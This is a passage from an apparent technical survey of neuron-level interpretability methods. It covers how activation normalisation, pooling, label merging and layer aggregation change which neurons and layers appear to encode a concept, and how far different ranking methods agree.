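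Most failures came from rare concepts. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 tokens are place names and that a neuron has an activation of 1 on those and 0 on the rest. The difference of means is 1. Deleting half of the place-name labels leaves the mean on the labelled tokens at 1. The 50 unlabelled place names are now averaged with almost 100,000 other tokens, which raises that mean only to 0.0005, so the difference falls to 0.9995. Intersection over union drops from 1 to 0.5, and the correlation drops from 1 to about 0.71.

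The same arithmetic applies when we rank neurons for a fixed concept. A neuron that fires on all 100 place names and on 100 other tokens has a difference of means of 0.999, almost the same as the perfect neuron's, although half the tokens that activate it have nothing to do with places. For a rare concept, ranking by difference of means will therefore mix neurons that respond only to the concept with neurons that also respond to other things.

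Oikarinen and colleagues say that passing these tests is only a minimum requirement. Cosine similarity did well in all of them, but they hesitate to recommend it because it depends strongly on a neuron's average activation. The choice of examples can also make a good measure unreliable. To reduce the labelling needed, some studies compute the correlation on a sample in which half the inputs are those that activate the neuron most and half are random. With such a sample of 50 inputs, the correlation detected extra labels for only 60% of neurons, and its result on neurons with known functions fell from 0.88 to 0.66.

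## Compared with what? How normalisation changes the answer

When the six neurons are ranked by difference of means, most of the top half are in layer B, where activations are larger. This may reflect the layer's scale rather than the concept, just as the difference between a warm day and a cold one is a larger number in Fahrenheit than in Celsius. Researchers therefore normalise, or rescale, scores before they compare neurons, layers or models. The choice of normalisation method can change which neurons and layers rank highest.

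### Why raw scores are not comparable

The scale of a single MLP neuron's activation is partly arbitrary. The rescaling that shrank A1's probe weight without affecting the model would also make A1's difference of means ten times as large. Most current models can be rescaled this way because a neuron's activation is the product of two factors, one of which is linear in the neuron's weights.

In the residual stream, scale also depends on depth, because the stream is a running total and sums of many vectors tend to be long. If each of L layers adds an independent vector of length 1, the sum is about √L long, according to a simple estimate in *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025). That is 5 after 25 layers and 10 after 100. The stream grows faster if the layers' outputs point partly in its own direction, which is natural, according to *Scaling Adaptive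 Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026), because each layer takes the stream as its input. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025), Csordás, Manning and Potts measured rapid growth in Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B on ten maths problems. Individual layers' outputs grew more slowly than the stream, so most layers in the second half changed it by a much smaller proportion than those in the first half.

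This growth affects comparisons of raw activations more than it affects the model's computation. In most current language models, each block works on a copy of the stream that has been rescaled to a standard size. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) explains that the block's output therefore depends far more on the stream's direction than on its length. Suppose a concept shifts the stream by 0.5 after layer 3, where the stream has a length of 10, and by 2 after layer 30, where it has a length of 50. The raw shift is four times as large after layer 30, but as a share of the stream's length it falls from 5% to 4%. MLP neurons take the rescaled copy as input, so their activations need not grow with the stream, although they can still differ between layers, for example because some layers have larger weights.

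A few dimensions of the residual stream are on a different scale from the rest. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) studied these "rogue dimensions" in four early transformers. In the final layer of one of them, XLNet, one of the 768 dimensions had a mean activation of 180, while the others averaged −0.084 with a standard deviation of 0.77. In all four models, one to five such dimensions dominated cosine similarity, a standard measure of how alike two vectors are. Removing one dimension from XLNet's final layer changed the similarities between pairs of words so much that the new values explained only 3% of the variation in the original ones. Yet setting that dimension to zero hardly changed the model's predictions.

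Many of the rogue dimensions responded to full stops or to the first token of the input, and such a dimension can score highly for an unrelated concept. Suppose a dimension is 50 on full stops and 0 on everything else, and 5% of the comparison tokens are full stops. Its mean is then 0 on place names and 2.5 on the comparison tokens. Only B1 in the six-neuron example has a larger difference of means, even though this dimension does not distinguish place names from other words.

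Later models have even more extreme values. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examined the roughly 40,000 numbers in the residual stream of LLaMA2-7B for a short sentence. At most four were "massive". The largest exceeded 2,000, against a median size of 0.2. They were always in dimensions 1415 and 2533, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break. Setting the four values to zero destroyed the model's ability to predict text, but replacing them with their averages over many texts made almost no difference. The model depends on them as constants, so they carry very little information about a particular text. They can still distort a concept score, since one value of 2,000 among 1,000 comparison tokens shifts a dimension's mean by 2.

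Leaving out the first token and punctuation would remove most massive activations from such a comparison, but not the dimensions that are large on many tokens. Sun and colleagues found ten of these dimensions in LLaMA2-7B, none of which had massive activations.

Comparisons between models have the same problem. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports maximum activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 30 to 40 in the final layers of Llama-3-8B and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. The extreme dimensions differ even between copies of one model. McClendon and colleagues compared three versions of Pythia-410m trained with different random seeds, and no dimension was among the top three in more than one version. In models they trained themselves, the peak size of the massive activations was roughly proportional to 1/√λ, where λ is the strength of weight decay, a training setting that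 continually shrinks the weights, so quadrupling λ would roughly halve the peak. A difference in raw scores between two models may therefore reflect different weight decay settings.

### Dividing by a neuron's spread

One remedy is to divide each neuron's difference of means by its standard deviation. The third column below shows the result for the six neurons.

| Neuron | Difference of means | Divided by standard deviation | Difference of means, standardised within the layer |
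|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.2 | 2.5 | −0.46 |
| A2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.93 |
| A3 | 0.6 | 3.0 | 1.39 |
| B1 | 3 | 0.5 | 1.14 |
| B2 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.16 |
| B3 | 0.5 | 1.0 | −1.30 |

The order is now A3, A1, B2, B3, B1, A2, which is also the order by AUC. The top three are now mostly from layer A instead of layer B, although the activations have not changed. B1 falls from first to fifth because its activations vary so much. The full-stop dimension falls from 2.5 to about 0.2 because its standard deviation on the comparison tokens is about 11.

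The table uses the spread within each group of tokens. More often, researchers compute z-scores: they subtract a neuron's mean over all tokens from each activation and divide by its standard deviation over all tokens. For a given concept, the difference between the z-scored means ranks neurons exactly as their correlation with the label does, and correlation was one of the few measures that passed the tests of Oikarinen and colleagues. But the largest possible difference depends on how common the concept is. If a share p of all tokens has the concept, the maximum is

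1 / √(p(1 − p)),

which is 2 for a concept on half of all tokens and about 10 for a concept on 1% of them. A difference of 2 means perfect separation in one case and a fairly weak neuron in the other.

Z-scoring activations can change which layers appear to contain the most neurons for a concept. In *Effect of Post-processing on Contextualized Word Representations* (2021), Sajjad, Alam and colleagues repeated Durrani and colleagues' search for neurons that encode parts of speech, once with raw activations and once with z-scores. BERT's last layer contributed the fewest top neurons of any layer with raw activations but was among the largest contributors with z-scores. In XLNet, z-scoring took the embedding layer (the lookup table before the first transformer layer) from no top neurons to more than any other layer.

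This happens because the search ranks neurons by probe weights, and penalising large weights puts neurons whose activations vary little at a disadvantage. Z-scoring removes that disadvantage.

The experiment was preliminary, covering a single property and two old models, and it does not establish which of the maps is right. Other results in the paper do suggest that classifiers using raw activations missed information in the last layers. When the task was to judge whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, z-scoring raised the accuracy of a classifier using XLNet's last layer from 66.6% to 82.2%. Z-scoring only shifts and rescales each dimension, so the information must already have been in the raw activations. Timkey and van Schijndel reached a similar conclusion. Raw cosine similarities suggested that the final layers had lost much of the meaning of words, but after standardisation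 these layers matched human judgements of word similarity about as well as the middle layers, or better.

Dividing by the spread has two drawbacks. Z-scoring erases differences in how much neurons vary, which can be a sign of their importance, as Sajjad and colleagues point out. It can also exaggerate tiny differences in activation. A neuron with a mean of 0.001 on place names, a mean of 0 elsewhere and a standard deviation of 0.0002 scores 5.0, well above A3, but it contributes almost nothing to the model unless its outgoing weights are very large. A similar effect may explain why z-scoring made the word vectors worse in the last two layers of RoBERTa, where activations vary very little. Sajjad and colleagues suspect that it amplified noise.

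### Standardising or ranking within a layer

We can also standardise the scores within each layer. For the last column of the table, we subtract the average of a layer's three differences of means from each difference, then divide by their standard deviation. A3 now ranks first and B1 second. B1 still ranks high because this method corrects for the scale of the whole layer but not for the noise of a single neuron.

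Standardising within each layer sets every layer's average to zero, so no layer can have a higher average than another. If all the scores in layer A were a hundred times smaller, its standardised scores would still be −0.46, −0.93 and 1.39. Ranking within a layer has the same effect, since every layer has one neuron in first place and one in tenth, however weakly the layer encodes the concept. Either method can identify neurons worth examining in each layer, but neither can show that a concept is in one layer rather than another.

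Dividing all of a layer's activations by the same number, such as the typical length of the residual stream, allows comparisons between layers, but that number may depend mostly on an outlier. In XLNet's final layer, the dimension with a mean of 180 raises the typical vector length from about 21 to about 181. Dividing by that length makes the scores of the other 767 dimensions more than eight times smaller than they would be without the outlier.

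### Ranking over the whole model

Lo and colleagues' concept saliency depends only on a neuron's rank among all neurons in the model. A single extreme score therefore does little harm, because the top neuron gets the same saliency however far it leads. Timkey and van Schijndel also used ranks, replacing each entry of a word vector with its rank within the vector. The rogue dimensions still tended to take the top or bottom ranks, but they no longer dominated. Agreement with human judgements improved in every layer of every model, though often by less than with standardisation.

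Lo and colleagues rank neurons by differences of means. Unless the activations are rescaled first, this score, and therefore the ranking, favours noisy neurons such as B1 and layers with large activations.

Ranking also discards the size of the gaps between scores. Three neurons with scores of 3.0, 2.9 and 0.1 get the same ranks as three with scores of 3.0, 0.2 and 0.1, although two neurons score high in the first case and only one does in the second. Ranking also fixes in advance how many neurons exceed any cutoff, not just how many score 1.0. If saliency falls in equal steps from 1.0 to 0.02 over the 50 groups of a model with 5,000 neurons, exactly 500 neurons score above 0.9, whether the concept is place names, verbs or something made up by labelling tokens at random.

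A saliency of 1.0 also means different things in models of different sizes, because the top 100 neurons are 2% of a model with 5,000 neurons and 0.02% of one with 500,000. Within one model, a neuron can rise in the ranking because others have fallen, even if its own activity hasn't changed. This complicates studies that track ranks through pruning and retraining.

### A neuron's share of its layer's output

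All of these methods start from activations. A neuron with a high activation may still have little effect on the stream if its outgoing weights are small. For this reason, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, a search for MLP neurons that predict when a language model will give a false answer, compared what each neuron writes into the stream with the output of its whole MLP block:

CETT = length of (activation × writing vector) / length of the MLP output.

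The hidden unit in the "Paris" example had an activation of 1.5 and the writing vector (0, 0.4, −0.2, 0.6). It therefore adds the vector (0, 0.6, −0.3, 0.9), of length 1.12, to the stream. If the output of the whole block is (1, 0.5, −2, 0.5), with a length of 2.35, the neuron's CETT is 1.12 / 2.35 = 0.48. The neuron's arbitrary scale doesn't affect CETT, because ten times the activation and a tenth of the writing vector give the same product. Turning CETT into a score for a concept also requires comparing tokens with and without that concept. Gao and colleagues averaged the values over the tokens of each answer and trained a probe on the averages.

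They interpret CETT as the fraction of the information flow that comes from one neuron, but these fractions do not add up to 1, because the neurons' outputs can cancel each other. Suppose the only other active neuron in the block writes (0, −0.6, 0.3, −0.8). The block's output is then (0, 0, 0, 0.1), and the two neurons have CETT values of about 11 and 10. A high value can therefore mean that the neuron writes a lot or that the block writes very little.

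CETT also doesn't account for the size of the block's output relative to the stream. A neuron with a value of 0.2 changes the stream by 4% of its length if the block's output is 20% as long as the stream, but only by 0.2% if it is 1% as long. Since Csordás and colleagues found that most later layers contribute relatively little, neurons with equal CETT values in an early and a late layer will often change the stream by different amounts. Dividing by the stream's length instead would make the layers comparable in this respect, though outliers can dominate that length too.

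Papers also use the name CETT for different quantities. In *ReLU² Wins* (2024), it stands for "cumulative errors of tail truncation", the relative error in a block's output after dropping all neurons whose contributions fall below some threshold. *Sparsing Law* (2024) uses this error to choose a separate threshold for each layer, because a single threshold for all layers is hard to determine. The score of Gao and colleagues is the special case of dropping a single neuron. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) expand the name as "Contribution Estimation Through Token-level Traits" and multiply the activation by the length of the writing vector, without dividing by the block's output. Their version corrects for the arbitrary scale of individual neurons but keeps the differences in scale between layers, so it can rank neurons differently from the score of Gao and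 colleagues.

### Does steering get easier as models grow?

Units matter for interventions as well as scores. In their audit of 17 language models, Wu and colleagues examined steering, which means adding a vector to the residual stream to push a model towards a concept. Their vector for Paris was the average residual stream for sentences about Paris minus the average for neutral sentences.

They began with a common recipe, which multiplies the vector by a fixed number, adds it at a fixed relative depth and measures how much more likely the first token of a target word becomes. The effect grew steadily with size across five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. This doesn't by itself show that steerability emerges in larger models, because the same multiplier disturbed some models more than twice as much as others. The vector was between 12% and 27% as long as the residual stream,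 with no clear relation to model size.

Wu and colleagues then set the strength as a fraction of the norm (length) of the residual stream vector. They also changed the measure of success, so that a Paris vector, for example, now had to raise the log-probability of words such as "Eiffel" relative to words for a matched concept, Tokyo. For each model, they tried three layers and five strengths on 24 concepts. They picked the best combination of layer and strength on three quarters of the concepts and measured its effect on the remaining quarter, repeating this until each quarter had been held out once.

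Steering worked at every model size, with average effects of 9.4, 17.2, 6.9, 13.2 and 13.1 from the smallest model to the largest. The slope was +0.31 per doubling of model size, with a 95% interval from −0.11 to +0.73, so there was no significant trend.

That is weak evidence that size makes no difference. At the upper end of the interval, the effect would grow by about 3.3 over the whole range of sizes, compared with an average effect of 12. The interval also reflects only the choice of concepts and treats the five models as fixed, although they come from separate training runs and their effects vary irregularly. An ordinary regression on the five models' averages gives an interval of roughly −3.7 to +4.3.

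A fixed layer and strength can also create the opposite impression. In a test with eight concepts, Wu and colleagues steered two thirds of the way through each model, with a vector whose norm matched the residual stream's. The share of concepts that passed all their checks was 50%, 88%, 25%, 50% and 25% in the five models, which looks like a collapse in the larger ones. With 24 concepts and the held-out choice of layer and strength, the share was between 71% and 100%. Every model did best at about 80% of its depth, so the hand-picked layer was too early for all of them. More strength did not always help. In Llama-3.1-8B, a Paris vector at 0.2 times the residual norm moved an everyday story to a Parisian street, but at 0.35 the model just repeated "Parisian".

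To find out which choice had produced the original trend, Wu and colleagues kept the new measure and the 24 concepts, and separately varied the units and how the layer and strength were chosen. None of the four combinations showed a significant trend. The slope was +0.22 (−0.02 to +0.62) with raw units and a fixed layer and strength, and +0.31 (−2.87 to +4.05) with normalised units and a held-out choice of layer and strength. Raw units alone therefore do not explain the original trend, which was no longer significant once the measure of success changed. They conclude that the trend depended on combining raw units, the first-token measure and a fixed layer and strength, and that correcting any one of these removes it.

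This claim is less well supported than it sounds. One interval barely includes zero, and another is wide enough to include both a steep rise and a steep fall. The researchers attribute the wide intervals to using three prompts per concept instead of six, but the narrow interval for raw units came from the same reduced set of prompts.

They also caution that vectors of equal relative norm may not affect the model equally. Outlier dimensions are one possible reason. In XLNet's last layer, for example, a vector with 10% of the residual norm has a length of 18, which is almost the combined norm of the 767 dimensions other than the outlier. Without the outlier, 10% of the norm would be 2.

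## How do neuron scores become a statement about a layer?

A claim such as "grammatical case is in the middle layers" summarizes thousands of neuron scores. To reach it, researchers combine pieces of words into words, words into sentences, detailed labels into broad ones, and neurons into layers. They must choose how to do each step, and a different choice can place the concept in a higher or lower layer, even with the same model and text.

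### From pieces of words to sentences

Models split long or rare words into several tokens, but most linguistic labels apply to whole words, so researchers must decide which token's activations represent the word. *Subword Pooling Makes a Difference* (Ács, Kádár and Kornai, 2021) compares nine options in two multilingual models with 12 layers each. Finnish nouns usually show their grammatical case in the ending, and a probe for case on layer 6 of one model, mBERT, reached 90.7% accuracy with the word's last token and 33.0% with its first. The choice matters less in English, where mBERT splits only 14% of words, compared with 67% in Finnish.

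The gap was larger in the lower layers. For Finnish case, the last piece was up to eight times as accurate as the first, so where the ratio was that high, the first piece was right at most about 12% of the time. Someone who used only first pieces would see accuracy climb with depth and might conclude that the model computes case in its middle layers. Case can be read from the last piece much earlier, presumably because that piece contains the case ending from the start and attention takes several layers to carry the information to the first piece.

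Scoring a whole sentence also requires choosing how to combine the activations on its tokens. Suppose a sentence of 20 tokens contains one place name, and a neuron's activation is 2 on place names and 0 on everything else. The sentence's score is 0.1 if we average over the tokens, 2 if we take the maximum, and 0 if we use only the last token and the name comes earlier. Attention can bring information about the name to the last token, but only in later layers, so using only the last token should tend to place a concept in a later layer than averaging does.

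Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Layers*, looked for the best layer to probe in 25 models on 13 datasets. When the probe read an average across tokens, the best layer was an early one in 61.1% of runs. This changed to a late layer in 66.8% of runs when the probe read only the "CLS" token, a special token that many models use to represent the whole text. The two figures may cover different mixes of models and tasks, but the same reversal appeared within the group of models trained to compare sentences.

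The layer where a probe's weights peak can depend on which token the probe reads. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that combines all layers to predict where a model's answer comes from. When the probe read the last token of the entity in question, its weights peaked at layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B, 14 in Mistral-7B and 18 in Qwen2.5-7B. When it read the first token of the answer, they peaked at layers 16, 19 and 21, respectively.

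Other concepts are less sensitive to how tokens are pooled. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), averaging over tokens instead of reading the last one changed the AUC for sentiment by at most 0.015 in three models, and none of the differences was significant. For rhetorical questions, the effect depended on the dataset. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) compared several pooling methods in two large models. On one dataset, averaging over the last five or ten tokens often worked about as well in the middle layers as reading only the last token, but on another it often did worse.

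### Which labels, and compared with what?

A single layer profile for part of speech combines many labels, whose individual profiles can differ. In all four models that Durrani and colleagues studied, the top neurons for foreign words were mostly in or near the last layer, while those for adjectives were mostly in the embedding layer or the one after it. De Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, also found part-of-speech information spread over different parts of a Dutch and a multilingual model.

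The way labels are merged also affects the result. In the ranking method that Durrani and colleagues took from Dalvi and colleagues, a label whose probe weight is spread over 40 neurons adds more neurons to the list than one whose weight is concentrated in four. Nouns need more neurons than interjections, so the merged profile mostly reflects where the noun neurons are. Merging does not account for how often a label occurs in text, whereas a probe's accuracy depends mainly on frequent labels.

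Researchers must also decide whether to compare a concept with all others together or with each in turn. Zhao, Choenni and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, did both while searching for neurons that respond to particular cultures. They recorded how often each neuron had a positive activation on questions about each of 25 cultural groups. One score is the distance between a neuron's frequency for a culture and its average frequency over all groups. Another, ConAct, is the gap between the neuron's highest and second-highest frequencies across cultures.

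Suppose neuron P is active on 50% of tokens for Japan, 49% for South Korea and 10% for each of the other 23 groups. Its average across the 25 groups is 13.2%, so its score for Japan is 36.8 percentage points if we measure distance from the average, but one point if we measure the gap to the runner-up. Neuron Q is active on 30% of tokens for Japan and 10% for every other group, so its distance is 19.2 points and its gap is 20. P therefore ranks far above Q by distance from the average but far below it by gap to the runner-up. If neurons like P, which respond to several related cultures, tend to be in different layers from neurons like Q, the layer profile for Japan will depend on which score is used.

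### From neurons to layers

After division by the standard deviation, the six neurons of the running example have scores of 2.5, 0.2 and 3.0 in layer A and 0.5, 2.0 and 1.0 in layer B. There are several ways to summarise them:

| Layer statistic | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 1.90 | 1.17 |
| Highest score | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Number of neurons above 0.4 | 2 | 3 |
| Number of neurons above 1.5 | 2 | 1 |
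| Share of the model's top three neurons | 67% | 33% |
| Accuracy of a probe on the whole layer | 97% | 87% |

Layer A is ahead on most of the statistics, but layer B has more neurons above 0.4, because B1 just passes the cutoff and A2 doesn't. With a cutoff of 1.5, layer A is ahead again. The highest score depends on a single neuron, and a layer with more neurons has more chances of a high score. The mean goes down if many of a layer's neurons don't encode the concept, even if a few encode it perfectly.

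A layer's share of the top neurons depends on how long the list of top neurons is. It also depends on the size of the rank groups that Lo and colleagues use for concept saliency, since every neuron in a group of 100 gets the same score. If we put the six neurons into groups of two, the top group is A3 and A1, so layer A has all of the most salient neurons. With groups of three, the top group also includes B2, and with groups of four it includes B3 as well, so the layers are tied.

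Averages can also summarise the whole model. *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) averages the selectivity index over the units in each layer of an image classifier and then averages the layers. This weights every layer equally, so a unit in a layer of 64 has eight times the influence of a unit in a layer of 512.

### What a probe on a whole layer measures

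The last row of the table does not summarise the individual scores in the way the others do. It shows how well an ideal linear probe could tell concept tokens from other tokens using all three neurons of a layer together, if the neurons vary independently, their activations follow bell curves and half of the tokens have the concept. Under these assumptions,

accuracy = Φ(½ √(sum of the squared scores)).

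Suppose a layer C has 100 independent neurons that each score 0.4. None is among the top three or above the cutoff, and each alone would classify only 58% of tokens correctly. A probe on all 100 would reach 98%, slightly more than layer A, although every other statistic in the table would put layer C last. If the 100 neurons were exact copies of each other, their scores would be the same, but the probe would reach only 58%. The accuracy of a layer probe therefore depends on how the neurons vary together, which their individual scores do not measure.

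A probe also doesn't show which layer produced the information, because later layers inherit what earlier ones wrote to the residual stream. This tends to make layer profiles flat. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports results for a truth probe on every layer of seven Qwen2.5 models. The probe did little better than chance on the first layer, and the best layer was always between 64% and 80% of the way through the model. In the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, the probe's error was 0.084 lower at the best layer than at the last. In the largest, with 72 billion, the difference was only 0.018. Saying that truth is at layer 64 of 80 in the largest model is therefore a much weaker claim than saying it is at layer 16 of 24 in the smallest.

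The profile also depends on which activations within a layer the probe reads. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, trained over 144,000 probes on eight points in each layer, including the MLP neurons and the residual stream. Across 270 combinations of vision model and dataset, the most accurate probe read MLP neurons in 64.8% of cases and the residual stream in 5.9%. Reading the last layer's MLP neurons recovered 41.9% of the possible improvement over reading that layer's residual stream. Picking the best layer of the residual stream recovered only 31.9%, even though the researchers used the test results to pick it. One likely advantage of the MLP neurons is that they usually outnumber the residual stream's dimensions, so the probe has more features to use.

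### Crediting a layer only with what it adds

Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, tried to separate what a layer contributes from what it inherits. For each layer l of BERT, they trained a probe on a weighted sum of that layer and all earlier ones, with weights that the probe learns. The layer's contribution is the improvement over the probe that stops one layer earlier:

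Δ(l) = score of probe l − score of probe l−1.

They then averaged the layer numbers, weighted by these improvements, to get an "expected layer":

expected layer = Σ l · Δ(l) / Σ Δ(l).

If the probes for layers 0 to 3 score 60%, 80%, 88% and 90%, the improvements are 20, 8 and 2 points, and the expected layer is (1 × 20 + 2 × 8 + 3 × 2) / 30 = 1.4. In the 24-layer version of BERT, ranking the tasks by expected layer gave the order in which traditional language software performs them: parts of speech, then sentence structure, then semantic roles (who did what to whom), then coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing).

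The expected layer excludes labels that are already correct at the embedding layer (layer 0). For parts of speech, these were 89% of the labels in the examples studied, so the result describes the minority of words that need context.

Tenney and colleagues also measured which layers get the most weight when a probe can use the whole model. This measure gave the same order of tasks, but for many tasks the largest weights were in layers 9 to 20, while the largest improvements came in layers 1 to 7. The weights often peaked at or just after the last layer that still improved the score. This makes sense if later layers keep information from earlier ones. Easy examples are solved early, but a probe does best when it reads a layer where the hard ones have been solved too.

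Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, reproduced the pattern but doubted that it reflects the nature of the tasks. They sorted the examples by context length, the distance between the first and last word that the label concerns. For several tasks, examples with longer contexts had a higher expected layer. At every length they compared, labelling grammatical dependencies had a lower expected layer than labelling named entities. But if the dependency examples all span at least nine words and the entity examples three to five, dependencies appear to have the higher expected layer. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a difference that holds within every subgroup reverses when the subgroups are mixed in unequal proportions.

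Slobodkin and colleagues could produce 196 of the 5,040 possible rankings of seven tasks by varying the mix of lengths for each task. Some of these rankings require extreme mixes, but some pairs of tasks also switched order when both tasks were given the length distribution that one of them has in the real data.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, addressed another problem with subtracting scores. Suppose a probe on the embedding layer labels 90% of words correctly, because most words almost always have the same part of speech. A later layer might keep only what is needed for the remaining, ambiguous words. A probe on this layer alone might reach 30%, so subtracting the baseline gives −60 points, although the layer has information that the embeddings lack. Conditional probing gives the probe both sets of activations:

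conditional score = score(embeddings + layer) − score(embeddings alone).

If the combined probe reaches 99%, the layer gets a score of +9.

Conditional probing changed some layer profiles. In ELMo, a pre-transformer model with two layers above the embeddings, simple subtraction gave 0.20 bits of part-of-speech information in the first layer and 0.16 in the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, halving the apparent decline. In the 12-layer RoBERTa, the apparent fading of part-of-speech information in later layers came only from the loss of information that was already in the embeddings. The profiles for named entities and sentiment did not change.

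Hewitt and colleagues conditioned on the embeddings, so their scores measure what a layer has that the embeddings lack. Conditioning on layer 6 would better measure what layer 7 adds to it. Even then, layer 7 could score well just by converting existing information into a form that a linear probe can use.

### Word forms in lower layers, syntax in higher ones

In 2020, Durrani and colleagues instead joined all layers of a model into one vector (9,984 neurons for BERT) and trained a single probe on it, using each word's last subword to represent the word. They then found the smallest set of top neurons that came within half a percentage point of the full accuracy and counted how many were in each layer. These neurons were mostly in lower layers for parts of speech and word meanings, and mostly in higher layers for CCG supertagging, a task that requires detailed knowledge of sentence structure.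 BERT was an exception, with top neurons for every task spread over all layers.

They argue that a joint probe gives a clearer picture than separate probes. In a transformer version of ELMo, earlier work had found that layer 1 was the best for parts of speech, with layers 2 and 3 almost as good, whereas the joint probe clearly favoured layer 1. But both results could occur even if all three layers contain the same information. If neurons in several layers are near-copies, the penalties in a joint probe can make it favour one layer's copies over the others. Near-copies are probably common, since the survey by Sajjad and colleagues cites an estimate that 85% of neurons in pre-trained models are redundant.

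The lists also differ in length. In BERT and XLNet, 400 neurons were enough for parts of speech, but supertagging took 1,500. The transformer version of ELMo needed 430 for parts of speech and 2,365 for supertagging. Each of that model's layers has 1,024 neurons, so the list for parts of speech could fit into one layer, while the list for supertagging must span at least three. Syntax is therefore spread over more layers partly because its list is longer. The length also depends on the tolerance. When Durrani and colleagues allowed a loss of two percentage points instead of half a point, the list of 2,365 neurons shrank to 716.

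A longer list of neurons can shift the result towards higher layers only if the neurons further down the ranking tend to be in higher layers than those at the top. Comparing the top 400 neurons for every task would show whether the syntax neurons are still in higher layers.

### Culture neurons

Zhao and colleagues also counted top neurons per layer, but they grouped almost everything else differently. They gave three vision-language models English questions about photographs from different countries. For each culture, they pooled all text and image tokens from the questions the model answered correctly and selected the top 1% of MLP neurons in the language part of the model. An image usually takes up many more tokens than a short question, so the counts probably reflect the images more than the words.

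In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has 28 layers, the selected neurons clustered in the first layer and in layers 6 to 8, although the paper's introduction describes concentrations in mid-to-late layers. The distribution across layers also changed with the score. In LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B, scoring neurons by distance from their average over cultures selected mainly neurons in layers 15 to 24, whereas ConAct, which measures the gap to the runner-up culture, selected relatively more in layers 0 to 6. Both scores use the same recordings, so the difference comes entirely from whether each culture was compared with the average or with the runner-up.

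Switching off the neurons that ConAct selected in Qwen lowered accuracy by 5.5 percentage points on questions about the matching culture and by an average of 0.6 points on questions about other cultures. This supports the choice of neurons but not the layer profile, because the experiment switched off a culture's neurons in all layers at once.

Zhao and colleagues also pooled seven Spanish-speaking countries into a single group. In Qwen and in Pangea-7B, a model with a closely related language component, this group had unusually many neurons in layers 0 to 5. They suggest that early layers process cues that these countries share. Whether or not that is right, pooling would change which neurons are selected. For example, a neuron that is active on 70% of tokens for Mexico and 10% for everywhere else has a gap of 60 points when Mexico is treated separately. In the pooled group, its frequency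 falls to about 19% and its gap to 9 points. A neuron that is active on 40% of tokens for all seven countries and 10% elsewhere has no gap when the countries are separate, but a gap of 30 points when they are pooled.

Pooling thus replaces neurons for single countries with neurons for whatever the countries have in common, which could shift the profile if the two kinds are in different layers. But pooling does not always shift it towards the first layers. Zhao and colleagues also pooled four Indonesian groups, and in Qwen an unusually high share of the neurons for these groups were in layers 6 to 8. Pooling seven randomly chosen countries would show how much of the Spanish pattern is due to Spanish.

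## Do different methods find the same neurons?

Papers usually rank neurons with one method and then describe the top ones as the neurons that encode a concept. That description is too strong if a second method, applied to the same model and text, picks mostly different neurons. Some disagreement is normal because the methods rank neurons by different properties. How literally we can take any single list depends on how much the methods disagree and why.

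### Three rankings of the same 768 neurons

Antverg and Belinkov ranked neurons by the difference of means, by the weights of a linear probe and by the greedy search with a Gaussian probe. They counted each of the 768 residual-stream dimensions of multilingual BERT as a neuron. They compared the top 100 neurons of each ranking for 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer, such as gender in Spanish at layer 2.

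Two random lists of 100 neurons would share about 13 (100 × 100/768), and three would share about 1.7. The three methods shared more than 1.7 in all 156 combinations, so they do not choose at random. But two shared neurons out of 100 are enough to exceed 1.7, so the methods could pass this test and still agree very little. The linear probe and the difference of means usually agreed most, which makes sense because both look for neurons that separate the labels.

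The methods also differed in consistency across languages. For grammatical number, 70 of the top 100 neurons by difference of means were the same in Spanish and French, while the Gaussian search rarely found the same neurons in two languages. Antverg and Belinkov suggest that this may be a weakness of the Gaussian search. But consistency doesn't prove that a method is better, because difference of means favours neurons with large activations, and a neuron with large activations in Spanish text probably has them in French text too.

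### A good probe can hide a bad ranking

Without an answer key, researchers usually judge a ranking by training a probe on its top neurons and measuring the accuracy. Often this is the same kind of probe that produced the ranking. The accuracy then depends on both the neurons and the probe, as these invented numbers illustrate:

| | Well-chosen neurons | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Strong probe | 92% | 88% |
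| Weak probe | 85% | 75% |

If one paper tests random neurons with the strong probe and another tests well-chosen neurons with the weak one, the random neurons score higher, 88% to 85%. A comparison is fair only within a row, where the probe is the same.

Antverg and Belinkov therefore gave the linear and the Gaussian probe the same seven rankings: the three originals, their reverses, and a random one. In almost half of the 156 combinations, all original rankings beat the random one, which beat all reversed ones, as one would hope. In other cases, once the probes had enough neurons, the Gaussian probe was more accurate with random or even bottom-ranked neurons than the linear probe was with its own top-ranked neurons. In the remaining cases, the Gaussian probe did so badly that the linear probe was more accurate even when using random or bottom-ranked neurons.

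Holding the probe fixed changed the rankings. The linear probe did better with the Gaussian method's choices than with its own for small sets of neurons, but worse for larger sets. The greedy search tests every neuron for its first pick, but it examines a shrinking fraction of the possible sets as the list grows. It also tends to skip informative neurons whose activations do not follow a bell curve.

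### Control tasks

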